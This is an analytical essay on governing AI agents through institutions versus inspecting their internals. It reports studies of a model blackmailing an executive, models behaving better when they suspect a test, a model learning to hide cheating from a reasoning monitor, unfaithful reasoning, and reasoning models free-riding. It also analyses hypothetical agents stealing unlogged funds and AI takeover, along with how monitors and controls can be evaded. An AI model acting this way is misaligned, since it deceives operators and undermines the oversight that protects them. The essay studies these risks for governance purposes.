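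| All three others contribute | 200 | 250 |
| None of the others contributes | 50 | 100 |

Contributing 100 points adds 200 to the pool, and the contributor gets 50 of those back. A player therefore gains 50 points by keeping the 100, whatever the others do. But if everyone keeps their points, everyone ends up with 100 instead of 200.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, cooperated less than ordinary language models in games of this kind. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a repeated version in which agents could also choose whether to join a group whose members could punish one another. Some ordinary models kept cooperating at a high level, while reasoning models tended to take a share of the pool without contributing.

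An observer who assumed only self-interest would have predicted the reasoning models better than the ordinary ones. This is encouraging for institutions that rely on penalties, because an agent that works out which choice benefits it most should also notice when a penalty changes the answer. In the example, a penalty of more than 50 points would make contributing the better choice if the agent were sure to be caught, and so would a penalty of more than 100 points if it had an even chance of being caught. Cooperation without penalties looks less likely, though, because most of the strongest models now reason this way.

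There is less evidence on whether announcing a penalty is enough to deter agents. The market experiment on collusion can't settle this, because the firms under enforced rules both read about the penalties and paid them. Vaid's results suggest that agents don't always respond to consequences they have only read about. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it had failed, although the failure should have discouraged them.

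*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* includes games in which a player can pay to punish someone who behaved unfairly. Human players often do so even when they gain nothing, which helps sustain cooperation. The reasoning models punished less. Agents like these seem unlikely to enforce a norm at their own expense, so an institution that used outside agents as enforcers might have to pay them.

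### When the agent takes the situation for a test

Almost all this evidence comes from tests, and models may behave differently when they recognise one. Anthropic checked for this in its blackmail scenario by telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a real deployment, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

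If recognising a test caused the difference, test results could be very misleading. Suppose a model that behaves this way recognises four tests out of five. Its measured rate would be

0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1% ≈ 16%,

although its rate in situations it took to be real would be 55%. A model that became better at recognising tests would also seem to become safer, even if its behaviour outside tests stayed the same.

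The newer results don't show the same pattern. In Lynch and colleagues' research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. It therefore behaved slightly worse when it mentioned a test, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. No other model mentioned tests as often, and models from developers other than Google did so in at most two of 20 runs.

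Neither study randomized whether the model would take a run for a test, so something else about the run might have affected both what the model wrote and what it did. What a model writes is also an imperfect sign of what influences it. A model may respond to the artificial details of a scenario without mentioning them, or it may mention a test because its training data contain many discussions of such scenarios.

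People also behave differently when watched, but we know roughly what makes them feel watched, so we can allow for it. A language model might recognize a test from an unlikely company name or an overly tidy inbox, and these cues may change with the next version. Logs of an agent's real work avoid the problem of artificial tests, but routine work rarely gives an agent a reason to break a rule.

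## Whether AI institutions can do without inner transparency

We rarely know how a stranger would behave if they had a strong reason to break a rule, and we still hand our car keys to mechanics. Some people conclude that AI agents need good institutions more than they need inspection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human cooperation rests mainly on roles, norms and incentives.
2. Roles, norms and incentives work without anyone knowing a particular person's inner states.
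3. AI agents respond to them well enough.
4. So institutions for AI agents need no inner transparency.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support, because "mainly" allows for exceptions. Suppose a company's agents make a thousand decisions a year, and a mistake would cost $100 in 999 of them and $10 million in the other one. Rules and incentives might be enough for the 999 without any inspection, but those decisions account for only about 1% of the money at risk. Employers already vet people more carefully for posts where they could do great harm.

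People do rely mainly on roles, norms and incentives when they deal with strangers in familiar settings, but it is less clear that these would work as well with strangers who have unfamiliar kinds of minds. A customer at a garage who knows nothing about a particular mechanic's thoughts still knows a great deal about how people think.

### Whether machines face a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people expect too much transparency from algorithms that help decide such things as who gets bail or a loan. A judge who refuses bail has to give reasons, but nobody examines the judge's brain, and the reasons may rationalise a hunch. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm should have to give the same kind of explanation, covering what it took into account and what it was trying to achieve. Demanding more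 could keep accurate tools out of use. *The Psychologist* reports a similar argument from a team of psychologists, who think we overrate how well we understand human decision-makers.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply with the example of the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018. Saying that the plane's stability software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down is accurate but doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that designers can change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can change a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does.

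The crash shows why investigators need to know how a failed system worked, but it doesn't show that everyone who deals with a system needs to know beforehand how it works.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, makes an objection that matters more for institutions. We can't see how human brains produce decisions, but they do so in much the same way from person to person and from year to year, so we can predict that someone will duck if you swing a bat at their eyes. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes, so experience with one may not help us much in predicting the next. Hill's concern is this variability, so he would be just as wary of new kinds of humans who varied as much, and less wary of an AI that stayed the same while people observed it for a long time.

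This seems right, and it means the higher standard for AI depends on how much we know about a given kind of agent. But thousands of tests on an unchanged model could provide much of the missing knowledge without anyone inspecting its internals, at least for tasks that resemble the tests.

### Copies, retraining and new names

Human institutions also assume that people have similar needs, a common upbringing, a lasting identity, something to lose and roughly equal power. AI agents may lack any of these, and institutions can compensate for some of these gaps better than others.

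An AI agent has no bodily needs, so an observer has to infer its goals from its instructions, which are useful but not conclusive evidence. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers build AI agents to optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

Because people have separate bodies, most of their mistakes are also independent. A tired mechanic in one garage doesn't make mechanics elsewhere tired, but copies of an agent can all fail together. Suppose a hundred garages each have a 1% chance of placing a bad order on any given day. If their agents fail independently, about one garage a day places a bad order. If the agents are all copies that fail in the same circumstances, most days have no bad orders, but about once in a hundred days every garage places one. The average is the same, but a supplier that can easily correct one bad order a day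 may not cope with a hundred at once. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when financial markets lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

Language models have something like a common upbringing, since they learn from human writing and know most human norms. But a developer can retrain a model over a weekend, and even narrow training can change its behaviour broadly. An institution could treat a retrained agent as a newcomer with no record, but developers would need to report each new version.

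Institutions can do the most about identity. Hadfield and Koh note that people's legal identities are an invention. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames so that it could tax people, and ancient Athenians had to be registered citizens to own land or use the courts. Governments could similarly require every AI agent to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for what it does. Assigning that responsibility would be difficult, because few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent.

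A register would also have to settle what counts as the same agent. When one of a thousand copies cheats, suspending all of them makes sense if the fault is in the model, but not if it is in one owner's instructions. The records must also be secure. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result that cooperation breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their own records.

Punishing the agent itself is harder. According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari has asked what anyone could do to an agent with no money to lose and no body to lock up. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan answers that the law has never had to punish a non-human directly. In a paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years non-humans such as Roman associations, modern companies,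 Hindu idols and rivers have held legal rights, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. Törnberg's proposal to hold operators responsible follows this pattern.

Registers and liable operators can therefore make up for much of AI agents' lack of identity and of things to lose. But they don't reveal what an agent is trying to achieve or keep it from becoming much more powerful than the people who enforce the rules.

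### The case for institutions

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we don't need to know what AI systems want if we share good laws with them. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he asks what you would look for if you had to move to another country. You would want to earn a living without being robbed, and you wouldn't much care how the locals answered surveys about their values. Hanson recommends the same attitude towards robots. While they are about as capable as people, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are far more capable, humans would be like retirees living abroad on their savings, who mainly need the locals to respect their property.

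*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the obvious worry that a powerful AI would gain by taking a person's property if the property was worth more to it than the cost of taking it plus the value of what the person would have produced with it. If some land is worth $100 to the AI, seizing it costs $5, and the owner would produce $20 worth of goods on it, the AI gains $75 by seizing the land.

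Hanson answers that robots may use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. The AI would leave the owner alone if seizing the land weakened that law and cost the AI more than $75 in lost security. But robots might be able to exclude humans from the law's protection without weakening it for themselves. Ancient Rome had elaborate property law for its citizens while enslaving millions of people. Humans would then be safe only if they had some power of their own or if the robots valued the law for its own sake, which would again make human safety depend on the robots' values. In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson accepts that trade, contracts and law work only with others who are similar enough to us to use them.

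Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has forecast AI progress, goes further and treats AI risk as mainly a problem of poor institutions. Barnett expects billions of AI agents, and thinks future conflicts are more likely to pit some humans and AIs against others than all AIs against humanity. Laws and economic incentives would then affect the risk of a coup more than any one agent's values would. For example, agents that can't own what they earn have a reason to rebel. Barnett still regards alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as a problem, but expects companies' incentives to determine how much they spend on it.

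In a related proposal, the law professor Peter Salib argues in episode *44* of the podcast AXRP (2025) that letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people would make them less likely to attack humanity. This could work on agents with lasting goals that property helps them achieve. It would not make agents without such goals any less likely to attack, and it might give extra resources to agents whose goals are incompatible with ours. Choosing the right institution therefore requires some knowledge of what the agents want.

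Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, thinks the important question is whether AI agents can read the norms around them. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that people are "normatively competent", meaning that someone who arrives in an unfamiliar community can work out its rules by watching what it punishes. Hadfield wants developers to build this ability into AI agents instead of giving them a fixed list of values. Agents would also need digital institutions that settle what is acceptable when a rule is unclear, as courts do for people. Hadfield's laboratory is testing whether language-model agents get better at identifying a group's rules when they pay special attention to its punishments. The tests include "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

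An agent like this would cope much better with a new workplace than one that only followed a list of rules. But an agent that can predict what a group will punish can also predict which violations the group won't notice. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have understood the rules it broke in the British government's cybersecurity tests, so being better at reading norms wouldn't have prevented it from breaking them.

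Séb Krier (2026), a specialist in AI governance, would rely less on agents' willingness to comply and build the institution into the software around them. For example, a checking program could reject a correct answer unless the log showed that the agent had reached it by a permitted route, and agents might have to send messages to each other through a randomly chosen reviewer. Krier says that aligned models remain necessary, but rejects the objection that a clever enough agent will always find a way past such limits, comparing it to the idea that a fast enough car can ignore a speed bump. The comparison is fair when the agent can't avoid the limits, but a capable agent may find a way around them that the designers didn't know about.

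### When the agent knows more than its employer

Economists and lawyers use the word "principal" for the person an agent works for. Principals have traditionally used incentives, monitoring and enforcement to keep human agents loyal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains why each may fail with AI.

Bonuses and fines assume that an agent wants money, and an AI agent may not. A developer could make it want money, but this would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to solve. People also can't keep up with large numbers of very fast agents, and AI monitors may have the same faults as the agents they watch. Enforcement is difficult because switching off an agent disrupts others who depend on it. Making an agent value its freedom, so that it fears losing it, would also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

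Kolt's dilemma about money has a partial solution. The language models in the collusion experiment had no money of their own, but fines on their firms' profits still changed their behavior. An agent can therefore respond to incentives on its owner's behalf without becoming the owner's rival, but only while it pursues the goal in its instructions. Kolt also suggests that AI agents often do harm through incompetence, which incentives can't fix. Many errors still come from incompetence, but an agent that deletes another team's file and doesn't report it has a problem other than incompetence.

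Hanson is more optimistic. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argues that fears of AI agents gradually taking control don't fit what economists have learned about agents. Economists measure agency problems by "agency rents", the extra gains agents can make because their principals can't monitor them perfectly. In most economic models, these rents are modest.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found that this research provides little evidence either way. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas the worry is that advanced AI will think of actions nobody expected. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found that small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its results. Modest rents may not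 be reassuring, because AI agents could accumulate ordinary gains for years and then use them to take control.

Most of the models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…*, Stuart Armstrong argues that Hanson's case depends entirely on this assumption, because human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it. Carlier and Davidson answer that people would soon stop using AI agents if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. Stopping would help only if the first serious failures were small enough to learn from.

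*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have concepts for agents that secretly pursue their own goals, including ways to design rules that account for hidden information. These concepts may well be useful, but rewarding an agent for revealing what it knows works only if the reward is something the agent wants.

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrated the problem of a weak principal with an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and some are scheming to take the company. The child can interview them and give them trial tasks, but the schemers will do as well as the honest candidates because they know what the child is looking for.

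Real children with fortunes have more protection than this. The child in *Keech v Sandford* didn't need to understand leases to win the case against the trustee, but the judge did, and the judge was at least as capable as the trustee. If AI agents became much more capable than any human judge, the court would be in the child's position too, unless other AI systems helped it, and then it would have to decide which of those systems to trust.

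In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described "incentive methods", which place an AI in a situation where helping people is the best way to achieve its own goals, for example among other agents of similar power that would punish it for breaking the law. Bostrom noted that this works only while no agent can overpower the rest. He also considered paying an AI in secure digital tokens that it had been built to want. The people paying would still have to judge whether its work was good for them, which becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable.

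These arguments suggest that institutions will protect people less as AI agents gain a greater advantage over whoever enforces the rules. None of them shows that institutions will fail with the agents of 2026, which people can still switch off and whose work they can usually check.

### Law for agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that courts judge AI without deciding what it intends. The law already does this with people and companies. It can presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of an action, or ask only whether the person acted as a reasonable person would. Ayres and Balkin would apply both methods to AI programs and hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible, so a company couldn't reduce its duties by replacing an employee with a machine.

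A chatbot might invent a crime and accuse a real person of it. In the United States, a public figure who sues a human author for defamation has to prove that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot. They would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, testing the system and filtering its output. They also argue that the main reason to consider a person's actual state of mind is to protect human freedom, including the freedom to speak without fear of being held liable for an honest mistake, and that a machine has no such freedom to protect.

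In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think that legal intent is a tool for deciding who is responsible, as when a court convicts a company of a crime, and was never simply a report on someone's mind. Courts could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making any claim about its inner life. The practical difference is limited, since Gervais and Nay would also hold humans responsible. *Law-Following AI* (2025) discusses a further safeguard, designing agents to obey human laws.

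These proposals allow courts to compensate victims without looking inside an agent, but the standard of reasonable care may require developers to look. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the average harm it would prevent. Suppose inspecting an agent costs $20,000 and reduces the chance of a $50 million loss by a tenth of a percentage point. The inspection prevents $50,000 of harm on average, so a developer who skipped it might well be negligent. As inspection improves, the standard will more often require someone to examine an agent's intentions, even though the standard itself ignores them.

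### What inspection can show

The easiest way to inspect a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and about 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the monitored model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

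Models can also leave out what influenced them without any such training. In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the correct answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that describes a plan to cheat is therefore good evidence of a problem, but reasoning without one is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

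Researchers can also examine the computations inside a model. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The experiment doesn't show how much studying the internals helped, because the training data also contained clues.

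Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built a simple detector that measured the internal activity of Llama 3.3. It caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones, but they still didn't consider it a reliable defence. They knew which answers were deceptive because they had arranged the deception themselves, and the detector may miss a kind of deception that nobody has thought to create.

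These models are all old now, but the 2026 experiments on the assistant axis and on bad characters have similar limits. The experiments are strong evidence about the internal patterns that researchers adjusted, but they can't show that a model has no harmful goals, because nobody has a complete list of the patterns to look for.

### An agent that buys brake pads

Suppose a garage's AI purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a year, worth $200 each on average, and gets 2% of them wrong. The staff notice when the parts arrive and send them back, which costs $30 each time. These 20 mistakes cost $600 a year, so even inspecting the agent's inner states perfectly could save no more than that. A rule that a person must approve any order above $1,000 would prevent rarer and more expensive mistakes, such as an order for 4,000 brake pads.

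Ordinary records will often be enough for the garage to find out why a mistake happened. If it keeps the stock lists and messages that the agent received, it can check whether a list was out of date or an outsider sent a false instruction, without examining the model.

Some errors are harder to see. If the agent favours one supplier and pays 3% too much, the garage loses $6,000 a year, even though the right parts arrive on time. The owner could ask other suppliers for prices on fifty randomly chosen orders, which would probably reveal the pattern. If thousands of garages used copies of the same agent, a regulator could compare the prices they paid for signs of a shared bias. When the developer replaced the model, the owner could lower the approval limit for a few weeks until the new model had a record.

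The argument for doing without inner transparency works well here. The garage sees most mistakes soon after they happen, can reverse them cheaply, and can estimate the agent's error rate from many similar orders. It doesn't matter much whether the agent is loyal, careless or confused, as long as the owner can limit the damage and replace it.

### An agent with one chance

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to move money between its accounts, which hold $50 million. The agent discovers that during a software upgrade one night, it could send all the money somewhere beyond recovery and no log would record the transfer. The company doesn't know this. The agent might take the money because it has a goal the money would serve, or because someone tampered with its training.

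Penalties can't deter the agent, because the chance of catching it is close to zero and the loss is permanent. Its record doesn't help the company predict whether it will steal, either. Suppose that, given everything else the company knows, there is a 1% chance that the agent would take the money. An agent waiting for a safe opportunity to steal would make the same ten thousand correct transfers as an honest one, so a perfect record leaves the chance at 1% and the expected loss at $500,000.

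An inspection could tell the two apart. Suppose it flags 90% of agents that would take the money and 1% of those that wouldn't. If it doesn't flag this agent, the chance that the agent would take the money falls to

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.1%,

and the average loss to about $51,000. If it does flag the agent, the chance rises to about 48%, and the company should give the job to someone else. No penalty or record of past transfers could provide this information, because both kinds of agent behave identically until the night of the upgrade.

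The benefit of inspection depends on how well it detects dishonesty. Researchers can measure this only on agents they already know to be dishonest, usually because the researchers trained them to be. If the inspection would catch only 20% of agents that had become dishonest in some other way, a clean result would reduce the chance that an agent is dishonest from 1% to 0.8%.

The company should therefore start by removing opportunities of this kind. It could delay every large transfer by a day, keep the log on a separate system and require a second approval, which should come from a person or a different model. If two independent approvers each have a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.01%, but if they are copies of one agent, it could still be close to 1%. These precautions are probably more reliable than inspection. They also protect against some gaps the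 company doesn't know about, but not all of them, since an unknown gap may be in the software that imposes the delay.

The company could also stage a false opportunity and see whether the agent takes the money. This doesn't require knowing the agent's inner states, but the result means little if the agent realises it is being tested. Inspection can help with this problem too. In 2025 Anthropic found internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with recognising tests, and when researchers suppressed some of it, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A company with access to such methods could learn more from a staged opportunity than it could from the agent's behaviour alone. A company without them can still limit the amount of money the agent can access to what the company could afford to lose.
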